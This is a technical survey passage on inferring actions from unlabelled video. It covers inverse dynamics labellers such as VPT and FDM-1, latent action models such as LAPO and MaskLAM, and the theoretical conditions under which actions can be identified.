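In an early version of the method, the learner made its own labelled sample. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) had a simulated agent act at random and recorded each state, the action taken and the next state. They trained an inverse dynamics model on these records, then used it to infer the most probable action at each step of a demonstration that contained only states. The agent learned from the labelled demonstration by behaviour cloning. In an optional stage, the agent tried out its new policy, used the resulting data to improve the inverse dynamics model, and labelled the demonstration again. The method performed about as well as GAIL on several simulated tasks and learned faster once the demonstrations were available.

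Random exploration needs no human labelling, but it only covers what random actions can produce. In the video game Minecraft, collecting one log requires holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. Baker and colleagues estimate that a random player would do this with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. A labeller trained on random play would probably have no examples of collecting a log, and certainly none of using a furnace.

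For VPT, the OpenAI team hired contractors to play Minecraft normally while software recorded their keys and mouse. They trained their best labeller on 1,962 hours of this play. On contractor recordings kept out of training, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movements. The team also found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online. They trained a filter on 8,800 hand-sorted images to remove segments with watermarks, face cameras or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours for the labeller to annotate.

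The labeller needed about a hundredth as much data as a behaviour-cloning policy to predict the contractors' actions equally accurately. A smaller sample would also have been enough. Baker and colleagues trained labellers on different amounts of contractor play, then trained a policy on each labeller's output. The policies improved as the labeller's training data increased to about 100 hours, and hardly at all after that. The researchers estimated that a sufficient sample would cost about $2,000.

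The policy trained on the 70,000 hours of recordings controlled the game with the ordinary mouse and keyboard, taking 20 actions a second. It could cut down trees, swim, hunt and build a crafting table, but it made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further training on recordings of contractors building houses made it build 213 times as many tables and taught it to make stone tools. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the policy further on videos of the early game, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for the items leading to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for human players given the same goal. No earlier program was known to have made one. An agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning could not even collect logs reliably.

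### FDM-1

VPT's labeller had to cover only one game. In February 2026 the company Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1, a policy for general computer use built with the same three stages. The name stands for "forward dynamics model", the company's term for a policy. According to the company's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, contractors supplied 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings, about twenty times VPT's sample. The company trained FDM-1 on part of its 11-million-hour collection of screen video, but does not say how much.

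The labeller is a masked diffusion model. It takes in the video with a blank action next to each frame and estimates the probability of each possible action for all the blanks at once. It fills in the blanks where one action is most clearly the best candidate, then estimates the rest again with those answers in place. Each recording takes 16 rounds, and the easy actions filled in early help to resolve the ambiguous ones.

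Standard Intelligence had also tried a labeller that predicted each action separately, and found that typos were extremely common. Typos can arise when, for example, a "t" has appeared on the screen and the person is equally likely to have pressed the key in either of two neighbouring frames. A labeller that draws an answer for each frame separately will put a "t" in both frames a quarter of the time, producing a double letter, and in neither frame another quarter of the time. A labeller that fills in one frame first can take that answer into account when it fills in the other.

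Mouse movements need a compact code, because the cursor can move by any number of pixels between frames. FDM-1 splits each movement into horizontal and vertical parts, divides them by the width and height of the screen, and assigns each part to one of 49 bins. The bins get exponentially wider as the movements get larger. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, 24 bins in each direction and one for no movement could cover every distance if each bin were about 37% wider than the one before. One bin would then cover movements of about 9 to 12 pixels, and another would cover those of about 750 to 1,020. This keeps small adjustments precise, where precision matters most. FDM-1 also learns to predict the position of the next click along with each mouse movement, which helps it end long movements in the right place. Key presses, key releases and scrolls each have their own codes.

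The company's demonstrations show FDM-1 shaping a gear in the design program Blender and finding a bug in a mock banking app. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, it also steered a real car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys.

To test the inferred labels, Standard Intelligence trained one policy on them and another on the contractors' true labels. It compared the two on six kinds of computer task, with 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. The policy trained on inferred labels did better at hitting targets with the mouse, operating interfaces and remembering symbols. It learned typing and verbal tasks more slowly than the other policy, which the company attributes to noise from the labeller.

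An inferred label cannot be more accurate than a correct record of the same action, so the better mouse results most likely come from the greater amount and variety of footage. The company cut that comparison short because the contractor data ran out early and began to repeat. The test shows that a large set of inferred labels can be more useful than a small set of true ones. It gives little indication of how accurate the labeller is, and Standard Intelligence did not publish an accuracy figure for individual keys.

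### Why typing suffers from wrong labels

Errors in labelling keystrokes accumulate over a sequence. If a labeller gets each key right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets a 20-key sequence entirely right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. At 99% per key, the chance is 82%. Real errors probably cluster where the text is small or covered, so more sequences would be entirely right at the same average accuracy. Mouse errors do less harm. A click that lands five pixels off usually still hits the button, and a policy can observe the cursor's position and correct it.

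The effect on the policy depends on whether the errors are scattered or consistent. Let $C(\tilde a \mid a)$ be the probability that the labeller writes $\tilde a$ when the person did $a$. If this depends only on the action, behaviour cloning with unlimited data converges on

$$\hat\pi(\tilde a \mid o) = \sum_a C(\tilde a \mid a)\, \pi(a \mid o),$$

which is the human's behaviour with the labeller's mistakes mixed in. If the mistakes are spread thinly over many keys, the right key remains the most probable one, and a policy that always chooses the most probable key can ignore them. It will need more examples to find the right key than it would with clean labels. This fits Standard Intelligence's result, where typing kept improving but did so slowly. A more direct test would be to corrupt the contractors' labels on purpose and see whether typing slows down in the same way.

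Consistent labelling mistakes do not average out with more footage. If a labeller always writes Ctrl where the person pressed Cmd, training on more footage makes the policy assign a higher probability to the wrong key.

Choi and colleagues found that adding gameplay with inferred labels improved a robot-control model on one benchmark and worsened it on another. They first trained the model on 259 hours of people playing computer games with recorded inputs, then fine-tuned it to control robots. Adding 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay with inferred labels to the training data lowered its success rate on a benchmark for simulated robot arms from 96.6% to 92.2%, but raised it on a simulated navigation benchmark from 75.3% to 83.3%. They suggest that handling objects depends on precise human examples, while navigation benefits more from variety.

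### Labelling models for games and screen recordings

Choi and colleagues released their labeller, which covers many games instead of one. In six games it had trained on, its keyboard accuracy ranged from 61% in Minecraft to 86% in the shooting game Brotato. It did much worse in two games it had not trained on. Their results table lists 47.75% for Battlefield 6 (63% in their text) and 27.8% for the cartoon adventure Ogu and the Secret Forest. The Ogu score was still more than double that of a labeller trained specifically on Ogu.

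The labeller is also slow. The model card for open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* estimates that a high-end H100 chip needs about six seconds to process each second of video. At that rate, labelling an 11-million-hour collection would take 66 million chip-hours.

Office software poses a different problem, since long stretches pass without any input and then one click changes the whole screen. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, use one model to find when each action happened and what kind it was, and another to fill in the details, such as the position of a click or the text typed. Running both models on 39,000 YouTube tutorials produced 1.52 million steps. Training a computer-use agent on these steps before human-recorded examples raised its success rate on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark from 9.3% to 15.8%.

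The action finder's accuracy varied widely by type of action. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 for scrolling, 0.82 for clicks and 0.75 for typing, but 0.14 for single key presses such as shortcuts. It found only 8% of those presses. Policies trained on its output would learn from data in which people use the mouse far more, and shortcuts far less, than they really do.

In *Watch and Learn* (2025), Song, Song and colleagues returned to generating labels with a program. A script visited web pages, acted on them and logged about 600,000 transitions, which were used to train a labeller for 53,125 tutorial videos. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Watch and Learn* (2026), the script's actions included 45% clicks, 20% scrolls and 8% typing, with the typed text drawn from about 5,000 common English words. This avoids paying contractors, but people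 don't use spreadsheets this way. The labeller also receives only two frames at a time and has no action type for keyboard shortcuts, so it could not recover the Cmd+C in the earlier example.

*Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* is a smaller open model from the research group p(doom). Its model card describes a labeller for Mac recordings that takes ten frames, or two seconds of video, as input. It usually gets the direction of mouse movements right but is less reliable about their length.

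| Released labeller | Footage | Labelled sample | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (Baker and colleagues) | Minecraft | 1,962 hours of contractor play | 90.6% of key presses |
| Generalist-IDM (Choi and colleagues) | PC games | 259 hours of play | 61–86% of keyboard actions in six familiar games |
| Video2Action (Lu and colleagues) | Software tutorials | Screen recordings with logged inputs | F1 of 0.78 for finding actions; 66% of details judged correct on YouTube videos |
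| p(doom) | Mac screen recordings | Screen recordings with logged inputs | F1 of 0.86 on 44 clips |

These scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) also shows that overall accuracy can hide serious weaknesses. In the racing game Trackmania, players press the accelerator four times as often as either steering key, so a labeller that always answered "accelerate" would seem fairly accurate. The paper's best model, trained on 25 minutes of play, had an overall accuracy of 93.8% but an F1 score of 0.69 for braking. With an hour of the first-person game Cyberpunk 2077, the same design reached 91.1% accuracy, but its F1 score averaged 0.62 across five keys.

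### Where labelling fails

Some actions leave little or no immediate trace in the video. Pillai and colleagues give the example of a Trackmania player who brakes while the car is in the air. Steering into a wall may change only the angle of the wheels. Missing such a key press is harmless if the press has no later consequences, but it may affect how the car lands or use up a limited resource. Looking at more of the recording helps when the consequence appears later, as it does with copying and pasting. But when someone types a password that the screen displays as dots, later footage will not reveal the letters.

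In other cases, several actions look the same. When a Trackmania car was stuck against a barrier, the NVIDIA labeller mistook reversing to the right for driving forward to the left, because the camera was moving as well. In Cyberpunk it sometimes labelled backward steps as forward ones. The researchers suspect that it had partly learned how players usually behave, as one would expect from the second factor in Bayes' rule. Their best labeller was only slightly better at identifying Trackmania keys than a policy that had to predict them without seeing what came next. With so little training data, this may be due more to the small sample than to the method. The researchers recommend larger and more varied datasets, but point out that more data cannot remove an ambiguity in the picture itself.

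A little extra information can sometimes resolve an ambiguity. How far a given hand movement turns the view in a game depends on the player's mouse sensitivity setting. In Battlefield 6, the labeller built by Choi and colleagues initially got the scale of sideways mouse movements wrong by a factor of about three. After it received a short stretch of labelled play from that game, the scale was within 7%. In robotics, the labeller in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) was less accurate about wrist positions than a direct reconstruction of the human hand, so the project takes the wrist from the reconstruction and the finger joints from the labeller.

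Errors are hardest to notice when the footage differs from the labelled sample, because accuracy is usually tested on recordings from that sample. VPT's labeller was 90.6% accurate on contractors' play, but nobody could check its accuracy on the YouTube footage because there was no record of what those players pressed. One sign of a mismatch was that, after seven passes through the online footage, the policy began to get worse at predicting the contractors' actions while still improving at predicting the inferred labels. Baker and colleagues thought that the contractors might play differently or that their recordings might look different. Either difference could also have made the labeller less accurate online than in its test, although the policy's play did not get worse.

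Lu and colleagues checked their labels on YouTube videos by having people review 500 of them. The reviewers accepted a label if the action would plausibly have produced the change on the screen. This standard is reasonable when any action with the right effect will do, but reviewers can't use it to distinguish a shortcut from a menu click that does the same thing.

### Using the labelled sample later

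Some newer projects use their labelled data at a different stage. *Photon-1*, a model that Induction Labs released in August 2026, first trained on about 18 years of screen recordings without any action labels, as gmagazine reports. It learned to predict a compressed version of the next frame, at one frame per second. The developers then fine-tuned it on fewer than 35,000 labelled examples of computer use and trained it further with reinforcement learning. When it operates a computer, Photon-1 predicts the next state of the screen and then outputs an action to reach it. This is a kind of inverse dynamics that uses a predicted future state instead of a recorded one.

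Photon-1 outscored Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Induction Labs' internal benchmark. No one has compared Photon-1 with FDM-1 on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether a labelled sample helps more before large-scale training or after it. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) describes another approach, in which one model is first trained both to infer the action between two screens and to predict the screen that follows an action, and then learns whole tasks.

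Choosing actions to match a predicted future can fail because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns, the predicted change may be one that no available action can produce. Labelling recordings does not have this problem, because someone did produce the recorded change.

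## Learning action codes from video alone

An inverse dynamics model can label a large collection of video only after somebody has recorded a smaller one with the inputs logged. Latent action learning needs no labelled data until the last step. A program compresses the change from each frame to the next into a short code, called a latent action, and a policy learns to predict these codes as if they were actions. Researchers then use a small labelled sample to map the codes to real commands.

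The method works well in games where the player causes most of what changes on the screen. In street and kitchen video, much of the change comes from other people, the light and the camera, and the codes can describe those changes instead. Researchers have tried several ways to make the codes describe the person's actions. Two theoretical results give conditions under which unlabelled video contains enough information to recover the actions, but ordinary footage seldom meets them.

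### How latent action policies work

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced latent action policies, or LAPO, a design that many later systems adapt. Training starts with two networks that learn together. An encoder $q_\phi$ receives two successive frames and outputs a code $z_t$. A forward model $f_\psi$ receives only the earlier frame and the code, and has to rebuild the later frame:

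$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z \mid o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = f_\psi(o_t, z_t).$$

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

This loss does not use the true actions. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so the code only needs to carry what is new in the later one. Schmidt and Jiang limit how much the code can carry with vector quantisation, which replaces each code with the nearest entry in a limited, learned list. Suppose a character in a maze can step up, down, left or right, and nothing else moves. Four codes are then enough to rebuild every next frame perfectly, and the solution that uses the fewest codes assigns one to each direction.

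The encoder next attaches a code to every pair of frames in the video, and a policy learns by behaviour cloning to predict the code from the earlier frame alone. No game or robot accepts these codes as input. Developers therefore collect a few transitions with the true actions logged, run the encoder on them, and train a small decoder $d$ to turn codes into actions. The finished system acts by

$$a_t = d\big(\pi(o_t)\big).$$

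Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The video consisted of about eight million frames of skilled play by programs. With fewer than 256 labelled transitions for the decoder, LAPO matched a policy trained from scratch with four million steps of reinforcement learning. After four million steps of reinforcement learning, the pretrained policy reached the level of the skilled programs, while the policy trained from scratch reached 44% of that level. In most of the games, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the true actions.

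These recordings were favourable because the players were competent and the policy later played the same games from the same view. Even so, adding labelled examples eventually stopped helping. Schmidt and Jiang attribute this to codes whose meaning depends on the situation. In the game BigFish, for example, the codes for each true action formed four separate clusters. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise reports that LAPO tended to underperform on Procgen when labels were plentiful.

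A latent action also represents the visible effect of an action rather than the action itself, so when the effect is delayed, the code appears late. LAPO would give a press of Cmd+C the same code as doing nothing, because the press has no visible effect.

### Codes that rebuild the frame but miss the action

A perfect score on the loss does not guarantee a useful code. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, describes two degenerate solutions. In one, the encoder copies the whole later frame into the code, and the forward model copies the code into its output:

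$$z_t = o_{t+1}, \qquad f_\psi(o_t, z_t) = z_t.$$

Copying the whole image into the code brings the loss to zero, but the policy then has to predict entire images, and the decoder has to find an action in them. A small enough code cannot hold a complete copy. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, whereas a code chosen from a list of 256 carries only eight bits.

In the other solution, the forward model ignores the code. This can happen when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If $g(o,a)$ is the frame that follows when someone takes action $a$, and $\pi^*(o)$ is the demonstrator's fixed choice, the forward model can learn

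$$f_\psi(o_t, z_t) = g\big(o_t, \pi^*(o_t)\big),$$

which is correct whatever the code. If every driver in the footage takes the second exit, the forward model can predict the next car's path without help, and the encoder can output the same code for everything. Narrowing the code gives no protection against this. Fixed habits are also one of the conditions under which Foster and colleagues proved their guarantee for behaviour cloning. A demonstrator who is easy to copy from labelled recordings may therefore leave a code nothing to describe.

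The evidence on copying is mixed. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, saw no sign of it in simulated bodies, even after they stopped quantising the codes. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, found something close to copying in LAPA, a latent action model for robots that does quantise. They paired recordings of one robot with edited copies in which a different robot made the same movement, and gave the encoder an earlier frame of the first robot and a later frame of the second. If the code had held only the movement, the forward model would have drawn the first robot in its new position, but it did not.

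The forward model drew the second robot. Its picture matched the first robot's true next frame 7.3 decibels worse than in ordinary reconstruction, or roughly five times the squared error, but matched the second robot's frame only 1.9 decibels worse. The code therefore contained more than the movement. Lee and colleagues conclude that the forward model copies the future frame by way of the code. A milder explanation also fits, because the robot's appearance changed between the two frames they supplied and LAPA had learned to encode changes.

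### When other things move

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified, linear version of the method and connects it to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. Suppose a person's hand changes the picture with a variance of 1, passing buses change it with a variance of 9, and the two are unrelated. A code with room for one number leaves an error of 9 if it records the hand and 1 if it records the buses, so minimising the loss produces a code that records the buses.

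Lee and colleagues proved a related result, also for linear models. If distractors vary in every direction that the visual representation can register, then every code that minimises the loss contains information about what the distractors do next. They also split the average squared size of the disturbance into two factors: how often the distractors change and how strongly the representation responds when they do. Developers can't control the first factor, but they can reduce the second by choosing a representation that responds less to backgrounds.

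Nikulin and colleagues measured the damage in four simulated tasks, in which a cheetah and a walker run, a hopper hops and a humanoid walks. They collected 5,000 trajectories of skilled behaviour for each task. They played clips from a set of 60 videos behind the figures, shook the camera and changed the figures' colours. They kept these disturbances mild enough that behaviour cloning with every true action label could still recover most of the expert's performance. A score of 1 means matching the performance of that cloned policy.

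Each method then received all the unlabelled video and the true actions for between 2 and 128 trajectories, about 2.5% of the data at most. Plain LAPO did worse than discarding the unlabelled video and cloning the few labelled trajectories. The researchers made several changes and called the result LAOM:

- The encoder compares frames up to ten steps apart.
- The code has 8,192 numbers instead of 128, without quantisation.
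- The forward model predicts a compact summary of the next frame instead of its pixels.
- Training includes randomly shifted, rotated and tilted versions of the images.

Nikulin and colleagues measured how much action information the codes held using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict true actions from codes. LAOM's codes were eight times better than LAPO's by this measure, but task performance only doubled at best and barely beat cloning the labelled trajectories. A code with 8,192 numbers has room for both the person and the background. Although the probe can pick out the useful part, the policy has to learn to predict the whole code.

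The largest gain came from using the same labels earlier, while the codes were being learned. Wherever they had a label, the researchers also required a linear formula to recover the true action from the code. With 2.5% of the labels, the average score rose to 0.44, and they reported an average improvement of about 4.2 times. Labels also made small codes workable, since cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered performance by 16% with labels and 63% without. On background videos not used in training, the codes learned with labels predicted actions more accurately than an ordinary inverse dynamics model did.

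Nikulin and colleagues tuned their latent action models by checking the codes against the true actions, which nobody could do with real unlabelled video. LAPO had this advantage too, which makes its failure more telling.

### Separating the person from the background without labels

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, tried to do without labels during code learning. Their method, MaskLAM, starts from the observation that a body and its background usually occupy different parts of the picture. Someone draws a box around the body in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a ready-made segmentation program, traces its outline through the rest of the video. The outline gives a mask $M_{t+1}$ that is 1 on the body's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the loss counts only errors inside it:

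$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\lVert M_{t+1}\rVert_1}\,\big\lVert M_{t+1} \odot (\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1})\big\rVert^2.$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Buses in the background still appear in the input, but encoding them no longer lowers the loss.

Fechner and colleagues compared the methods on the four tasks that Nikulin and colleagues used, but with milder distractors, and on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. All results below are with distractors present. A lower probe error indicates a better code, and 100% performance means matching the expert that produced the recordings.

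| Method | True actions used while learning codes | Probe error, four body tasks | Performance, four body tasks | Probe error, robot-arm tasks | Performance, robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 0.51 | 7.6% | 0.31 | 63.6% |
| LAOM with labels | 128,000 | 0.22 | 56.6% | 0.14 | 78.1% |
| MaskLAM, SAM masks | None | 0.23 | 35.8% | 0.09 | 83.2% |
| MaskLAM, perfect masks | None | 0.21 | 37.8% | 0.09 | 84.3% |

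Compared with LAPO, masking cut the probe error by a factor of up to 3.51 and raised performance by up to 4.97. It also beat the method that used labels on the robot-arm tasks, but remained well behind it on the body tasks, although its codes were about as accurate. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes learned with true actions work better when the policy's own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations.

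MaskLAM still needs labels for its decoder and someone to point out the body. It also assumes that an action's effects appear on the body's pixels. This assumption suits a running cheetah better than a person at a computer, who does not appear in the recording and whose key presses change the screen. With a head camera, the wearer's hands shift in the picture whenever the head turns, so the mask cannot remove the camera's movement. The tests used artificial distractors, so MaskLAM's performance on everyday footage is still unknown.

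*GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 19,860 hours of real human video without action labels or recorded hand positions. It rebuilds the later frame through a network already trained to represent three-dimensional shape. A second ready-made model tracks points through the clip and estimates how far each moved in space, how it moved across the image and how the surface around it turned. GeoLAM subtracts the median image movement, which removes much of the shift caused by a panning camera. The code then has to predict this motion as well as the later frame.

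Xie and colleagues evaluated the codes on LARYBench, which tests how well simple predictors can recover robot movements and recognise activities from them. Compared with the best earlier model in the test, GeoLAM cut the average movement error from 0.60 to 0.29 and raised recognition accuracy from 45.62% to 71.22%. Without the motion estimates, the same design had an error of 0.46 and an accuracy of 68.76%. The motion estimates therefore account for much of the reduction in movement error but little of the improvement in recognition. They help to distinguish physical movement from changes in light or colour, but a passer-by's arm also moves through space, and the estimates do not identify whose arm it is. To control a robot, Xie and colleagues still trained a policy on labelled robot demonstrations.

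### Training on video and labelled robot data together

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WALA*, bring labelled data in while the policy is learning to produce codes. Their latent action model first learns from video to encode changes in depth and in image features that capture what objects are. A robot policy then produces codes of its own, which have to serve three purposes. They must resemble the encoder's codes, predict how the scene will change, and supply everything the final part of the policy needs to output a robot movement. For each training example the loss is

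$$\mathcal{L} = m\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}},$$

where $m$ is 1 if the example has robot actions and 0 if it is only video. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the other two terms count. Unlabelled video can therefore shape the same codes that control the robot.

On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, WALA succeeded 53.9% of the time with a tenth of the labelled demonstrations, compared with 18.1% for a policy trained only to predict robot actions. With all the demonstrations, the success rates were 75.2% and 54.2%. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues kept the labelled share at a tenth and added the rest of the training recordings as unlabelled video, which raised success by 13.9 percentage points. That video showed the same robot doing the same tasks, so the gain is little evidence that footage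 of strangers would help.

In another test, a policy that learned to predict scene changes without any earlier training on video reached 67.8%. That is 13.6 points above the basic policy, compared with 21 points for WALA, so much of the benefit came from making fuller use of the robot recordings. Human video did help in a smaller trial on a real robot. With 150 human videos of each new task and no robot demonstrations of it, successes on three tasks rose from 13 to 47 out of 90 attempts, though the policy had learned other tasks from labelled robot data.

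### When the codes must match the actions

These experiments don't show whether better training could recover actions from video alone or whether video lacks the necessary information. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, up to harmless relabelling. For codes, relabelling means "left" may be code 7 instead of code 2, as long as it is code 7 everywhere.

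Lachapelle studied a version of LAPO with a finite list of codes and an added penalty on randomness in the encoder:

$$\min_{f,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert o_{t+1} - f(o_t, z)\rVert^2 + \beta\, H\big(q(\cdot \mid o_t, o_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the encoder always gives the same code to the same pair of frames, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The analysis assumes finitely many actions, at least as many codes as actions, and a deterministic world, so that $o_{t+1} = g(o_t, a_t)$ exactly. The encoder and forward model must also respond to their inputs without sudden jumps. Under four further assumptions, every solution that minimises the objective gives each action a distinct code that is the same in all situations.

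| Assumption | In plain words | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| $g(o,a)$ is continuous in $o$ | A slightly different scene leads to a slightly different result of the same action | Moving the cursor one pixel decides whether a click opens a window |
| $g(o,a_1) \ne g(o,a_2)$ whenever $a_1 \ne a_2$ | Different actions always have visibly different results | Pressing Cmd+C looks the same as pressing nothing |
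| The situations in which people take a given action form a connected set | It is possible to pass gradually between any two of these situations without leaving the set | People turn left in two unrelated towns, with nothing recorded in between |
| For any two actions, the sets of situations in which people take them overlap | People faced with the same scene sometimes do one and sometimes the other | Everyone turns left at one junction and right at another |

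The proof first shows that under the first two assumptions the objective can reach zero, so the best solution rebuilds every frame perfectly and its encoder always picks a single code with certainty. For a given action, the probability of each code changes smoothly as the scene gradually changes. Since that probability can only be 0 or 1, it must stay constant. If the scenes are connected, the action therefore keeps one code throughout. If they form separate groups, "left" could be code 1 in one town and code 2 in the other, with the codes for "right" reversed. Schmidt and Jiang suspected this kind of dependence on the situation in their games.

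The overlap between actions rules out shared codes. If "left" and "right" had the same code, then at a junction where people do both, the forward model would receive the same frame and code for both. It could make only one prediction for two different outcomes, so it would sometimes be wrong and the loss would not be zero. The same argument rules out the ignored code, which depends on people never varying what they do. The short list of codes rules out the copied frame.

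The theorem describes the best possible solution with unlimited data and does not guarantee that training will find it. Its setup also requires the current frame and the action to fully determine the next frame, which excludes most distractors. For example, a bus that may or may not appear violates this requirement, regardless of whether the four assumptions hold.

### Telling choice from chance

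*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) allows the world to be random. In such a world, a video of a television whose channel keeps changing could come from a faulty set or from someone out of view using the remote control.

Suppose there are two channels, and each is equally likely to come next. The viewer may have two perfectly reliable buttons and press each half the time:

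$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 \\ 1/2 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Or the buttons may be unreliable, with each selecting its own channel only three times in four:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 \\ 1/2 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 3/4 \\ 1/4 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 \\ 3/4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No amount of video of this viewer can distinguish the two cases. Schur uses this example to prove that a single stream of behaviour does not in general identify the actions or their effects.

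Several viewers can provide the missing information if the recordings show who was watching. When the channel changes equally often for everyone, the set itself is the natural explanation. When it changes differently for different people, their choices must be involved, provided that they all use the same television. For viewer $e$, the chance of each next frame is

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_{a} p(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi_e(a \mid o).$$

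The buttons' effects, $p(o' \mid o, a)$, are the same for everyone; only the habits $\pi_e$ differ. For a given current frame, Schur collects the left-hand sides into a table $P$ with one column per viewer, the effects into a table $T$ with one column per button, and the habits into a table $\Pi$, so that $P = T\,\Pi$. Many pairs of $T$ and $\Pi$ usually fit, so Schur chooses the pair with the smallest $\det(T^\top T)$, which measures how far apart the buttons' effects are. Under this minimum-volume rule, the buttons are given no more influence than is needed to explain the differences between viewers.

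Suppose two buttons each select one channel without fail. Ann presses the first button 50% of the time and Ben presses it 90% of the time. Channel 1 therefore comes next in 50% of Ann's cases and 90% of Ben's:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $p$ and $q$ be the chances that the first and second buttons select channel 1. Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ 1-p & 1-q \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det(T^\top T) = (p-q)^2.$$

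Any mixture of the two buttons gives a chance between $q$ and $p$. To account for both viewers, the range from $q$ to $p$ has to include 0.5 and 0.9, and the narrowest such range has $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$. The rule therefore returns

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In this solution, the first button selects channel 1 90% of the time and the second selects it 50% of the time. Ben always presses the first and Ann always presses the second. The fit is perfect and the volume is 0.16, compared with 1 for the true answer. But the rule gives a solution in which both the buttons and the viewers' habits are wrong, because all of Ann's and Ben's indecision appears as randomness in the television.

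Choosing the largest volume would give the right answer in this example. It would fail in a home where the remote really was unreliable and Ann and Ben had fixed habits, because the recordings from the two homes would be identical. Telling the two homes apart requires recordings that rule out one of the explanations.

They do so if one viewer always presses the first button and another always presses the second. Channel 1 then follows in all of one viewer's cases and none of the other's, so the range has to run from 0 to 1. With two actions, this condition is also necessary, because the rule always sets $p$ and $q$ to the highest and lowest rates among the viewers. Schur's formal condition, that the habits be "sufficiently scattered", reduces to the same requirement.

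With more actions the condition is less strict, but for every action there must be somebody who never takes it in that situation. For example, six viewers would be enough to identify three buttons if each avoided one button and pressed one of the other two three times as often as the other, with all six combinations represented. Schur proves that the rule recovers both the actions' effects and everyone's habits if the condition holds in every situation, the effects are distinct and vary smoothly, and the situations are connected. Only the names of the actions are then missing, and a small labelled sample is enough to supply them.

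### How far real video meets the conditions

Recordings would first have to show who is acting. The Purmerend footage does not, because each car is an anonymous track and one driver may account for several tracks. Collections of head-camera video from paid wearers can include this information, since whoever pays the wearers can record which clips belong to which person.

Knowing who is acting helps only if identity affects the next frame only through the person's actions. Ann and Ben share a television, but two factory workers usually have different benches, tools, lighting and cameras. If sparks appear more often in one worker's video, that worker may be making different choices or using a different machine. A program that assumes both workers have the same surroundings would treat the difference between machines as a difference in behaviour.

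The comparison also has to be between people in the same situation. No two moments in a kitchen look exactly alike, so a program has to decide which differences to ignore, which is the distractor problem again. Schur also assumes that the number of actions is known, as it is for the buttons on a television remote, but a hand can move in endlessly many ways.

The requirement that some people never take a given action is probably the hardest to meet. Nearly all drivers brake at a red light, so there is little variation to learn from, and the few who never brake there are bad examples to imitate. Companies make the problem worse when they select skilled workers and ask them to follow the same procedure. The consistent recordings that result help with behaviour cloning if the actions are already known, but they lack the differences between people needed to infer unknown actions from video.

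The conditions in both positive theorems are enough for success, but codes can still be helpful when real video doesn't meet them. LAPO did well in Procgen, where some games hide part of the level and involve chance. Schur's conclusions can also hold in the situations that meet the conditions, even if other situations don't. His negative result is firmer, because choice and chance cannot be told apart from a single stream of behaviour unless something is added. That could be an outline of the person's body, which adds an assumption about where actions show up, or a few true labels, which add direct evidence.

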